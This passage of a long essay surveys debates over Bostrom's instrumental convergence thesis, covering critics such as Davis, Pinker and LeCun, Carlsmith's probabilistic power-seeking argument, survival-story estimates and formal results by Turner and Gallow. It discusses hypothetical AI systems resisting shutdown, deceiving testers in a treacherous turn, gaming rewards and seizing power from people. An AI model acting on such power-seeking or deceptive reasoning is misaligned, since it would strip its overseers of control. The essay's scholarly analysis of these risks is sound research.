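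Davis attacked the same premise with simpler examples. He noted that an elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't rule over mice. He also argued that a computer ten times as fast as another only saves time, because the slower one can do the same things if people are willing to wait. Rob Bensinger replied in February 2015 in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. He thought the time saved was the reason to worry, since a machine that thought a million times as fast as a human scientist could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. He admitted in a note that a discovery that required a new particle accelerator would have to wait for somebody to build one.

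Davis also thought that teaching a machine ethics would be one of the easier problems in AI. He argued that a machine brilliant at manipulating people must already understand what they consider moral, so programmers could simply tell it to comply. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people, all dead so that the machine couldn't manipulate them, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. As a backup, he recommended hiding a device inside the machine that would cut off its power or set off a small grenade.

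Bensinger answered that understanding somebody's values is different from sharing them. He added that the programmers would have to define an idea like "what Gandhi would prefer" before they had a machine clever enough to help define it. This reply is convincing against the claim that understanding is enough, but less convincing against the proposal itself, which Bensinger called interesting. Davis was disputing whether people could give the machine good goals or keep it from becoming too powerful, questions Bostrom himself calls loose ends. Davis did not object to instrumental convergence, and even advised that any machine with a "tendency toward self-preservation" should have an off switch it can't block.

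Bensinger complained more generally that the views Davis attributed to Bostrom were "all stronger than Bostrom's actual claims". Another reader, in *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, thought that Davis had not significantly misrepresented Bostrom. Bensinger is right that Bostrom never calls a superintelligence omnipotent or says that building one is easy. But Bostrom writes that once such a machine has a decisive strategic advantage, any attempt to stop it will fail, and Davis's version is close to that claim but leaves out the condition. MIRI's post mentions the thesis only in a note, as a reason to expect an AI to learn electrical engineering before impressionist painting. Bensinger didn't respond to the guess of "not less than 1/2".

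### Dominance and coffee

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected to a different idea, that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. In 2014 he wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Haggstrom (2019) quotes this with exasperation in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*. Pinker expanded on the objection in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that people like to dominate their rivals because they evolved by competing, but that a designed machine needn't be like that, and that "no law of complex systems" turns intelligent agents into ruthless conquistadors.

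Pinker doesn't name Bostrom in the article, and much of what he says about motives is compatible with Bostrom's view. His line "Being smart is not the same as wanting something" is close to the orthogonality thesis, and Bostrom's pi-calculating agent doesn't value domination for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis isn't a law about what all intelligent agents must do, though Bostrom's looser phrase "almost any intelligent agent" comes closer to one.

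Pinker also called the paperclip story self-refuting. In his view, it requires people who are clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it, and an AI that is brilliant but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. Bostrom has replies to both points. He thinks that tests can mislead people and that an AI could understand what they meant without caring. Pinker's practical objection is harder to answer. He quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who pointed out that an AI that designs a faster chip still needs a factory, energy and materials from all over the world to make it. That dependence makes it less likely that a machine could gain a decisive advantage in days.

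According to Haggstrom, Pinker repeated the same mistakes on a panel in Brussels in October 2017, including one that Haggstrom had tried to prevent minutes earlier by explaining Omohundro's and Bostrom's distinction between final and instrumental goals. Haggstrom was on the other side of that debate, so he is not a neutral source.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument to Pinker's in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They were arguing against films such as *The Terminator*, and mentioned neither Bostrom nor instrumental goals. When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, a commenter pointed out the omission, and several well-known researchers joined the discussion. A transcript is available as *Debate on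 Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said that in this toy problem the robot will necessarily press the button, even without hatred or a survival instinct. Zador replied that killing people is risky for a robot that isn't omnipotent, because others may retaliate.

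Both can be right. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the person will switch the robot off. The robot then has a 99 percent chance of delivering the coffee if it ignores the button, and is certain to succeed if it can press the button without risk. But if pressing the button gives other people a 5 percent chance of stopping the robot, its chance of success falls to 95 percent, and it does better to leave the person alone. Russell's example leaves out retaliation, much as Bostrom does when he assumes a machine has a decisive strategic advantage.

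LeCun also said that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself. Bostrom would probably answer that a robot maximizing its chance of success might stay on to check that the coffee had really arrived. LeCun thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that a specialized machine could always defeat one that went wrong. Russell replied that companies already gave powerful systems the wrong goals, citing Facebook's pursuit of clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had changed the goal when it saw the harm.

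Bengio suggested that part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. He wrote that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Nobody in the exchange named Bostrom, and Russell credited the argument to "Omohundro and others". In a later review of the debate, the researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, complained that it was confused because nobody had discussed how probable it is that seeking power is the machine's best option, given the real environment and their beliefs about what goals the machine might have.

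### What each reader kept

This table covers only selected readers, so it can't show which way of reporting the book was most common.

| Reader | Stance | Passage used | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danaher | Critical, with some sympathy | Quotes page 116 and paraphrases the thesis | Keeps "may", "could easily" and "would likely", but adds harm to the thesis |
| Brundage | Sympathetic | Paraphrases both | "Plausible" becomes "likely"; the thesis stays hedged |
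| Davis | Critical | Neither; retells the paperclip example | Has "may well be", then infers "not less than 1/2" |
| MIRI (Bensinger) | Defends Bostrom | The thesis, in a note | Gives no probability of catastrophe |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Sympathetic | Paraphrase the thesis | Keep "likely" and "broad spectrum" |
| Benthall | Critical | Quotes the thesis in full | Keeps them in the quotation and drops them in his own version |
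| Popular Science (Pinker) | Critical | Neither | Argues against a "law" |
| Scientific American (Zador and LeCun) | Critical | Neither | None to keep |
| Quillette | Critical | Paraphrases the title of chapter 8 | The question becomes "(very likely) doom" |

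## 2021 to 2026: how defenders restate the argument, and the charge of switching claims

In the first ten years, critics mostly disputed what Bostrom had added to the thesis, especially the claim that one machine could outpace everyone else. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, rebuilt the argument with many of those objections in mind. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI. He gave every premise a probability, which Bostrom had not done in chapter 8. He relied less than some earlier writers on capabilities rising very rapidly or on one actor dominating the world, and he tried not to assume that an AI maximizes a utility function.

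Bostrom's claim that an AI would have reason to seek unlimited resources is most convincing for a singleton that maximizes. Carlsmith did not assume one, so he needed another way to connect a machine's pursuit of more resources to the loss of humanity's future.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems that Carlsmith calls "APS", for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best people at some kind of work that brings real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could achieve by gaining power over people. An APS system needn't be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since it may beat people at only some tasks.

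Each premise is about the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Nearest counterpart in Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People are able to build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | None on pages 115 and 116, where he takes the machine's arrival for granted |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | None on those pages |
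| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | The claim that a humane goal takes special effort, combined with the thesis |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | The second half of the thesis, about what agents will pursue |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | The decisive strategic advantage |
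| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The last step of the default-outcome argument |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he now found more convincing. Doubling the third premise's probability to 80 percent would be enough by itself, and so would smaller increases in several. He had warned from the start that the numbers were unstable. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

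### Where the thesis comes in

Carlsmith states instrumental convergence separately from his six premises, citing chapter 7 of *Superintelligence*, and uses it mainly to support the third and fourth. In his version, an APS system that uses strategic planning to serve bad objectives will, "in general and by default", be at least somewhat prone to unintended power-seeking.

The word "fully" makes this prediction weaker than it sounds. Carlsmith counts a system as fully safe in this respect only if it would not seek power in unintended ways on any physically possible input, and as practically safe if it doesn't do so on the inputs it actually receives. A system that would try to seize extra computers in a rare emergency is not fully safe, but it may be practically safe if the emergency never happens. The hypothesis predicts only a failure to be fully safe. Carlsmith needs his third and fourth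 premises to argue that people will deploy such systems and that the systems will actually misbehave.

Carlsmith also improves on chapter 8 by making explicit how far an agent would go in pursuing resources, which Bostrom left unclear. His fourth premise requires damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, his fifth requires the disempowerment of nearly everyone, and he gives each its own probability. A reader can accept that AI systems will often seek some extra power and still reject either premise.

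Carlsmith's evidence includes an experiment at OpenAI in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, yet both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even locked away a ramp that was of no obvious use to them, because the seekers could use it to get over their walls. This supports the first half of Bostrom's thesis, that control over resources helps with many goals. It is weaker evidence about what careful developers should expect because, as Carlsmith points out, the trainers weren't trying to discourage this behavior. He adds that it is unclear how much planning these simple agents were doing.

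Some object that most people don't seem very hungry for power. Carlsmith answers that it depends on how hard power is to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because it takes enormous effort and will probably fail, but most would cross the street to pick up a check for a billion dollars. On this view, people seem to want little power largely because their abilities are close to everyone else's and because laws, rivals and their own consciences restrain them. An AI that could get power easily would be more like the person who could pick up the check.

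Carlsmith takes another possibility more seriously. Suppose an AI runs an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, tries to send electricity only to town A when it should also supply town B. It might make clever plans to favor town A without ever considering plans to gain power for itself. Training could produce this habit, since developers would presumably penalize any power-seeking they noticed. Carlsmith says this would be great news. But the AI would have to understand the world well enough to see that gaining power would help town A, yet consistently fail to act on that knowledge, which strikes him as "a delicate dance".

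So he treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about many AI systems rather than something that follows from the idea of an agent. He lists it among the parts of his argument most likely to mislead. Many systems may plan in a loose sense, but only a stricter sense of "planning" supports the prediction that they will seek power, and the two are easy to confuse. Bostrom doesn't give a comparable warning alongside the thesis, though his exceptions show that he didn't think it covered every agent.

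### Where the work of chapter 8 gets done

The third premise replaces Bostrom's point about programmers in a hurry. The pi agent has its goal because somebody chose one that was easy to write down, whereas Carlsmith is mostly concerned with goals that nobody chose. In one real case, designers rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Designers can also reward exactly the right thing and still not control which goal the AI learns. In an example Carlsmith made up, an AI learns to leave mazes whose exits always have a green arrow, but when the arrow is somewhere else, it heads for the arrow instead of the exit.

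These examples make accidental bad goals more believable than the pi agent does. They don't show that such goals would survive until a dangerous system was in use, and Carlsmith gives the third premise a probability of only 40 percent. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems unless the system successfully deceives its testers. Bostrom calls such deception the treacherous turn, but Carlsmith describes it as "a fairly specific behavior" that depends on particular incentives, and he thinks developers will be watching for it. He is more hopeful about testing than Bostrom is in chapter 8.

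Carlsmith's fifth premise plays the same role in his argument as the decisive strategic advantage does in Bostrom's, but it doesn't require a single winner. Many AI systems together might take power from people by breaking into computers, paying or deceiving human helpers, copying themselves and making people depend on them. Carlsmith doesn't assume they would succeed. He imagines people containing increasingly severe failures and responding with product recalls, new laws and international agreements. High-profile nuclear accidents, for example, contributed to large cuts in nuclear power use in some countries.

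This process of correction could fail in several ways. If AI systems increasingly build their own successors, progress may be too fast for people to learn from mistakes. Safe systems may cost more or work less well than risky ones, so the most careful developers fall behind. A system with long-term goals may also behave well for years after its release, until it has a better chance of winning. Carlsmith still thinks that people would more likely than not keep or recover control after a trillion dollars of damage, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage defeats every attempt to stop it.

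It would be a mistake to set the 5 percent directly against the sentence on page 115. Bostrom is writing about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, while Carlsmith's total includes a good chance that nobody builds APS systems by 2070. If we suppose that people can build them and have strong incentives to, his remaining numbers give about 10 percent. If we also suppose that safe ones are much harder to build, they give about 25 percent. All these figures allow for the precautions Carlsmith expects people to take, so none of them estimates a default outcome in the sense of what happens without special effort. They do show that a defender of the argument can think catastrophe quite improbable and still call the risk "disturbingly substantive". (Thorstad's criticism is aimed at this version as well as at Bostrom's.)

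### Whether the argument needs two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a different objection in 2021. They reduced the case that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argued that "intelligence" means something different in each premise.

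Häggström (2021) sets out Müller and Cannon's reasoning in his reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. The first premise uses general intelligence, for which Müller and Cannon quote the definition of superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book. It covers "virtually all domains of interest", including ethics. The second premise uses instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one happens to have. They argue that a machine with only instrumental intelligence might turn the world into paperclips, but a machine with general intelligence would be brilliant at ethics and would see that it shouldn't.

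Their two premises leave out instrumental convergence, so the objection isn't aimed at the thesis. Häggström brings the thesis into his reply, citing both the 2012 paper and the book. His summary keeps the word "likely" but describes an AI as adopting the instrumental goals "pretty much regardless" of its final goal. This is closer to Bostrom's informal "almost any intelligent agent" than to "many" or "a broad spectrum".

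Müller and Cannon had asked which failure defenders expect of a superintelligence: that it can't reflect on its goals, that it can but won't, that it reflects but never revises them, or that it revises them but doesn't act on the new ones. Häggström rejects the first option because a superintelligence can do any kind of thinking that people can, and the last because an AI's goals just are whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks it would sometimes reflect on its final goals, though nobody knows how often, and would rarely revise them.

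His reason is the one behind goal-content integrity. A paperclip maximizer would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by how many paperclips it would produce, and the switch would usually produce fewer. Häggström allows exceptions for bargains and threats. If a stronger AI promised to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximizer changed its goal, and to destroy every paperclip it found if the maximizer refused, the maximizer would agree to care about ecosystems.

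Müller and Cannon also complained that defenders seem to decide arbitrarily what a superintelligence can work out. An AI that plays the board game Go is supposed to realize that it can't win if someone switches it off, but not that killing everyone is bad. Häggström answers that the AI can consider both thoughts, but whether it accepts the second depends on what "bad" means. If it means "likely to lose me games of Go", then killing everyone needn't be bad, and an intelligent machine will avoid believing otherwise, as it avoids other false beliefs.

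This is a good answer to the claim that the argument is confused, because it shows that one notion of intelligence, skill at achieving goals, could be enough for both premises. But it assumes an AI with a fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked Häggström why the paperclip maximizer couldn't rise above its narrow outlook, and he replied that if it did, then maximizing paperclips had never been its goal. The goal must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier aim came along. That makes it true by definition that a paperclip maximizer won't abandon paperclips for moral reasons, but it leaves open whether the machines people build will be maximizers in this sense or could be persuaded to give up their goals.

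Häggström then discusses moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, and admits that it leaves some questions about the argument unsettled. Carlsmith similarly concedes that highly intelligent systems could still tend toward similar goals in practice, because the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible in principle. He doesn't expect any such similarity to come from some goals being objectively right, and he points out that a machine built to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it gets cleverer.

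### "Everyone dies" and the ways to survive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the strong claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superhuman AI. Soares had helped write the mathematical model of convergent goals nine years earlier. Yudkowsky has known Bostrom's ideas from the beginning. Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Yudkowsky and Bostrom belonged to the same online community of futurists, often corresponded, and later wrote a paper together.

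The title is still a conditional. Someone who is sure that governments will stop anyone from building superhuman AI could accept it without expecting AI to kill everyone. But it doesn't include the word "plausible", or any condition about a decisive strategic advantage or about whether anybody makes a special effort. A case in which people built a superintelligence carefully and lived would disprove the title but not Bostrom's sentence on page 115.

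Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, three philosophers, start from an equally blunt premise in *AI Survival Stories*. They consider the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then ask how one of those premises might turn out to be false, and describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientists never work out how to build extremely powerful AI.
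- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research, perhaps after a frightening accident.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy people.
- **Oversight.** Some powerful AI systems would destroy people, but people can always detect them and shut them down.

They compare this to tossing four coins, where humanity survives if any coin lands heads. They estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying each coin's chance of landing tails, given that the earlier coins did too. The table shows the chance that five imaginary people give to each way of surviving, if the earlier ways have failed.

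| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | about 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | about 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | about 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | about 66% |

Yudkowsky and Soares's title is about what happens once somebody has built the machine, so it concerns only the third and fourth ways of surviving. In that case, the moderate optimist puts the chance of destruction at 25 percent and the pessimist puts it at 81 percent. Even the pessimist therefore thinks the title overstates the danger. Only someone who gave both alignment and oversight almost no chance would agree with it.

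Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss the thesis when they turn to alignment. They point out that people could survive if powerful machines were merely indifferent to them, for instance if the machines cared only about obscure mathematics or left for outer space. Instrumental convergence is one reason to doubt that indifference would be enough, because even machines that don't care about people may want the resources people use. But they credit Bostrom and Omohundro with a thesis about goals that "any sufficiently intelligent organism" should develop, which is stronger than Bostrom's formal thesis and stronger than their own argument needs. They also give two other reasons to expect conflict, which have little to do with the thesis. Companies will want AI workers that help them beat other companies, and if the first powerful machines harmlessly left the planet, developers would build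 others that stayed.

Their argument doesn't depend on a single dominant machine either. They argue that millions of AI systems no cleverer than people could be dangerous if those systems ran much of the economy and many of the weapons. Like Carlsmith, they have replaced Bostrom's most disputed premise with one that is easier to accept.

Much of their pessimism about oversight comes from the length of time they consider, a few thousand years. Suppose each year carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI escapes control and destroys humanity. The chance of disaster is then about 5 percent over fifty years and about 63 percent over a thousand. So Carlsmith's 5 percent by 2070 and the moderate optimist's 6 percent are much further apart than they look, since the second is supposed to cover millennia.

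They also count different things as doom. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne include futures in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives, but exclude those in which AI systems hold political power and leave people a good deal of personal freedom. Carlsmith would probably count some of the excluded futures as the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which he thinks is very likely to be an existential catastrophe.

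Hawthorne and his co-authors say that their approach puts the burden of proof on people who doubt the risk, because they now have to explain how humanity will survive. This makes catastrophe the default in another sense, as the conclusion that remains if nobody tells a convincing story of survival. The exercise is useful for anyone who has only criticized stories of disaster. But it doesn't supply evidence for the premise that extremely powerful AI would destroy humanity, and a skeptic could fairly ask for that first. The probability shouldn't depend on the order in which people tell the stories. Carlsmith tried to check this in an appendix by restating his argument as reasons to expect survival. He got about a 95 percent chance of survival, which matches his original 5 percent chance of catastrophe, but he admitted that the test was weak because he was already used to his numbers.

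### What Bostrom has said since 2024

Bostrom lost his academic base in April 2024, when the University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which he had founded in 2005. That year he was promoting *Deep Utopia*, a book about a world in which the development of superintelligence has gone well. Some observers took the subject as a sign that he had become more optimistic, but he told Ough that although people can now see the matter more clearly, "there has been no fundamental shift in my thinking". He said that describing the risks had seemed urgent when he wrote *Superintelligence*, while a detailed account of the benefits could wait.

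Ough reports no probability of doom from Bostrom. Bostrom did say that he had become more actively aware of how little people understand the big picture, and that things nobody yet knows might radically change the overall conclusion. This resembles his warning in the preface to *Superintelligence* that many of its points were probably wrong. It is not evidence that he now forecasts catastrophe or that he has withdrawn the argument in chapter 8.

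Ough, like several early reviewers, turns "plausible" into "likely" when he summarizes *Superintelligence*. He writes that the book warned that creating superintelligent AI "is likely to be our final act – for good or ill", though a final act for good would be one after which machines solved humanity's problems. He also quotes a more substantial criticism from Seth Baum of the think tank GCRI, who considers the paperclip maximizer outmoded because AI seems to be developing into many systems rather than one that takes over the world. Baum thought it harsh to call Bostrom's forecast a mistake and allowed that the technology might still turn back in the direction Bostrom forecast. His point counts against the first premise of the default-outcome argument but not against the thesis on page 109.

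### The two charges

A reader who compares these versions may suspect a *motte-and-bailey*, asserting a strong claim and retreating to a weaker one when challenged. The strong claim would be "everyone dies", and the weaker, easily defended one would be "many agents are likely to seek resources". Defenders can complain, conversely, that critics refute a prediction of certain doom that nobody made.

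The first charge holds only if the same person makes the bold claim and then retreats to the cautious one. The frightening title is Yudkowsky and Soares's and the hedges are Bostrom's, so the contrast between them doesn't show that anyone switched claims. Almost any group of people would look evasive if a critic combined the boldest sentence from one book with the most cautious sentence from another.

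A milder version of the charge is that the argument has changed. Carlsmith reports that Tom Adamczewski, Ben Garfinkel and Richard Ngo suggested this in 2019, though Ngo's views have since changed. Carlsmith replies that the basic idea has stayed much the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad they might have reasons to disempower people. He doesn't regard a sudden takeoff as essential to it. That is a fair description of the idea, but the support for it has changed. In Bostrom's 2014 version the danger depended on one machine with a decisive strategic advantage, while in Carlsmith's it can come from many machines, none of which has that advantage on its own.

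However, changing one's premises in response to criticism isn't a motte-and-bailey. Carlsmith stated his weaker premises openly, gave a low overall probability, and later raised it, whereas someone retreating under pressure would have lowered it.

Bostrom comes closer to fitting the charge, because he makes both kinds of claim in one book. "Our fate would be sealed" in the preface is much stronger than "a plausible default outcome" on page 115. But he published the two together, and the charge would fit only if he defended the first by pretending he had only ever meant the second. He doesn't do this in his conversation with Ough. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also include a strong claim and a weak one in the same paper. Their second premise is that extremely powerful AI systems "will" destroy humanity, while their moderate optimist puts the risk at about 6 percent. But they introduce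 the premise as something that may be false and spend most of the paper on how it could fail, so a careful reader would not be misled.

Critics have a mixed record on the other charge. Müller and Cannon attack an argument that concludes only that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, and Häggström agrees that they have captured an important part of how people in the field think. In their first premise, the machine definitely escapes human control, whereas Bostrom says it "might" gain a decisive advantage. But restoring the "might" would make their objection neither stronger nor weaker.

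Carlsmith makes a stronger complaint about critics who say that people seek power only because they evolved to. Some of them, he says, never address the argument from usefulness. Its defenders reason that power helps with most objectives, so an AI with bad objectives will usually have some reason to want it. They don't infer that AI will seek power from the fact that people do. Carlsmith is objecting that these critics address the wrong argument, not that they exaggerate how certain its defenders are. MIRI's Rob Bensinger came closer to the second objection in 2015, when he protested that Ernest Davis had attributed stronger views to Bostrom than Bostrom had claimed.

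When critics attack the claim that doom is inevitable, a defender of Bostrom can still correctly reply that his word on page 115 is "plausible". Since 2025, the defender can no longer add that nobody claims more, because critics of near-certain extinction can quote the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

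## 2021 to 2026: philosophers test whether the thesis can carry the conclusion

Alex Turner complained that nobody in the debate between LeCun and Russell had considered probabilities. Turner, Smith and colleagues addressed this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), and the final version appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2021. Since then, several philosophers have examined whether results like this one support Bostrom's thesis, and whether the thesis could support the conclusion of chapter 8 even if it were true.

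### Counting the goals that favor staying on

The theorem is about a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of an agent that acts to earn rewards. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and each state has a reward. At each step the agent takes an action, which may change the state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible total discounted reward. Turner and colleagues consider this a reasonable way to formalize "highly intelligent agents".

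They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, where a goal is a *reward function*, a list of how much each state is worth. To find the power of a state *s*, start with V*(s, γ), the best total the agent could earn from there with a given reward function. Subtract R(s), the reward for already being in *s*, since the agent has no control over that. Then average over the reward functions the agent might have, and rescale the total to an amount per step:

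POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state stays there forever and earns the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2, so the agent's power is 1/2. If the agent can instead settle in either of two states, it will pick the better one. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the agent's power is 2/3. With a hundred states to choose from, it is about 0.99. Shutdown reduces the agent's power because it closes off every option but one.

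These figures depend on which reward functions are likely. For an agent rewarded only for being in the shutdown state, that state has the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't require guessing machines' goals, so they took any reward function and reshuffled its rewards among the states. An action does better on "most" reward functions if at least as many reshufflings favor it as favor the alternative.

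For example, a patient agent might be able to either shut down for good or stay on and settle in room A or room B. The three final states are worth 3, 2 and 1, in some order. Shutdown is worth 3 in two of the six possible orders, so the agent should shut down in those two cases and stay on in the other four. If there were 99 rooms, and all the final states were worth different amounts, shutdown would be best in only one case in a hundred.

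The theorem also covers much more complicated environments. Suppose the futures available if the agent stays on include a copy, with the states relabeled, of all those available if it shuts down. If the agent can't reach either set of futures another way, staying on is optimal for most reward functions. The proof doesn't assume a survival instinct or any other human-like psychology.

More power isn't always better, even in this model. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a case where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal only a third of the time. Similarly, if a large airport has flights to three cities and a small one has faster flights to two of them, the large airport offers more options, but a traveler equally likely to want any of the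 three cities should use it only a third of the time.

The theorem is also about agents that choose perfectly, and Turner and colleagues left it to later work to extend the theory to the imperfect policies that real systems learn. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, they conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They didn't prove this conjecture, which is much closer to chapter 8 than the theorem is.

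### An agent with random desires

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test the thesis on Sia, the imaginary superintelligence from the earlier draft *Instrumental Convergence?* He grants Bostrom two assumptions that he thinks people could fairly question. One is that Sia will have desires at all. The other is that, unless somebody designs them carefully, we should treat them as a random sample of all possible desires. (He points out that training her for a task might well make her want to do that task.)

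Sia's desires assign a number to every way the whole world could go. Gallow samples these desires randomly, so we don't expect her to like any one world more than another, and she is as likely to like a world more than average by a given amount as less than average by the same amount. We also can't infer how much she likes some worlds from how much she likes others. Gallow then gives her a choice of *n* acts and asks whether she has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing a particular one. This test is easy to pass, because an act can have a better than 1/*n* chance of being chosen and still be very unlikely.

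Before running the test, he separates the two halves of Bostrom's formal statement. He writes that being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one. He says that people who talk about what an AI "will be incentivised" to do often slide from claiming that something would be useful to have to claiming that it would be rational to pursue, and he calls this a motte-and-bailey. This charge is more precise than the ones about doom, because both claims are part of the thesis.

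Some people had told Gallow that a superintelligence would pursue resources and technology anyway, because the downsides of acquiring them would be so small. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the downsides are small is already assuming something about the superintelligence's desires.

In a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favor either, even if one is exterminating humanity and the other is gardening. With three or more acts, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance, at least if her desires follow a normal distribution. An act that could lead to many different worlds has an expected value near the average, because the good and bad possibilities partly cancel out. An act with one certain result may be wonderful or terrible for her, so it is more often the best option, and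 also more often the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, her chances of choosing each are 38, 33 and 29 percent.

He finds two more biases when one choice leads to another. Suppose Sia can keep her present desires and later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change her desires in a way that guarantees she will choose *a*. She may also care whether her desires change, so there are three possible results, two of which involve keeping them. If the three values come from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that the best result is one where she keeps her desires. For much the same reason, she tends to favor acts that allow more choices later. If a prize is available each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game, she will probably wait on the first day.

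Of the five instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, Gallow finds a bias only toward preserving one's goals, and no general bias toward survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. Cognitive enhancement might leave more to chance, since Sia can't know what she would decide after it. Keeping choices open can also mean risking death. Suppose a safe option guarantees her survival but ends the game, while a round of Russian roulette kills her one time in six and otherwise offers her the same choice again. Other things being equal, she is more likely to prefer playing if her desires are random. She might also have fewer choices in a world without people, because agents tend to force decisions on one another.

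He concludes that the thesis has "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false", and that the biases he found don't by themselves support Bostrom's conclusion about catastrophe. Even if one of them made Sia more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, she could still be unlikely to exterminate humanity. Similarly, people who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to choose either.

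### What happens to "plausible"

Gallow quotes the thesis accurately from page 109 of the book but misquotes the sentence on page 115. He repeatedly says Bostrom concludes that "the default outcome" of creating superintelligence is existential catastrophe. In a footnote he quotes more of the sentence and again writes "the default outcome" where Bostrom wrote "a plausible default outcome". He also says there that Bostrom hedges most of his claims and is less committal than Yudkowsky, so he knew Bostrom was generally cautious.

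The missing word doesn't affect his proofs, which are about what Sia would choose, but it matters when he compares them with Bostrom's conclusion. His abstract describes that conclusion as the view that superintelligence is "likely" to lead to catastrophe. Slight biases clearly can't establish that catastrophe is likely. But he comes close to partly agreeing that they help make it plausible when he allows that the grains of truth may give people reason to worry.

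A more serious problem is the way Gallow samples desires. On his assumptions, knowing that Sia loves a world with a million paperclips gives us no information about how she feels about a world with a million and one. Few of the goals that worry Bostrom are like that. The pi agent always prefers more digits and doesn't care how it gets them. On page 116 Bostrom writes of a "random or reductionistic final goal", and Gallow has tested only the random kind. If hurried programmers tend to choose goals that reduce to counting something, resources will be useful for a far larger share of those goals than of Gallow's random ones.

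He replies that real choices affect more than the final count of digits, and that we shouldn't rule out the possibility that Sia would rather not interrupt her calculations to break humanity down for its atoms. This is a fair warning about real systems, but it doesn't apply to an agent that wants only digits.

### Whether more resources promote a goal

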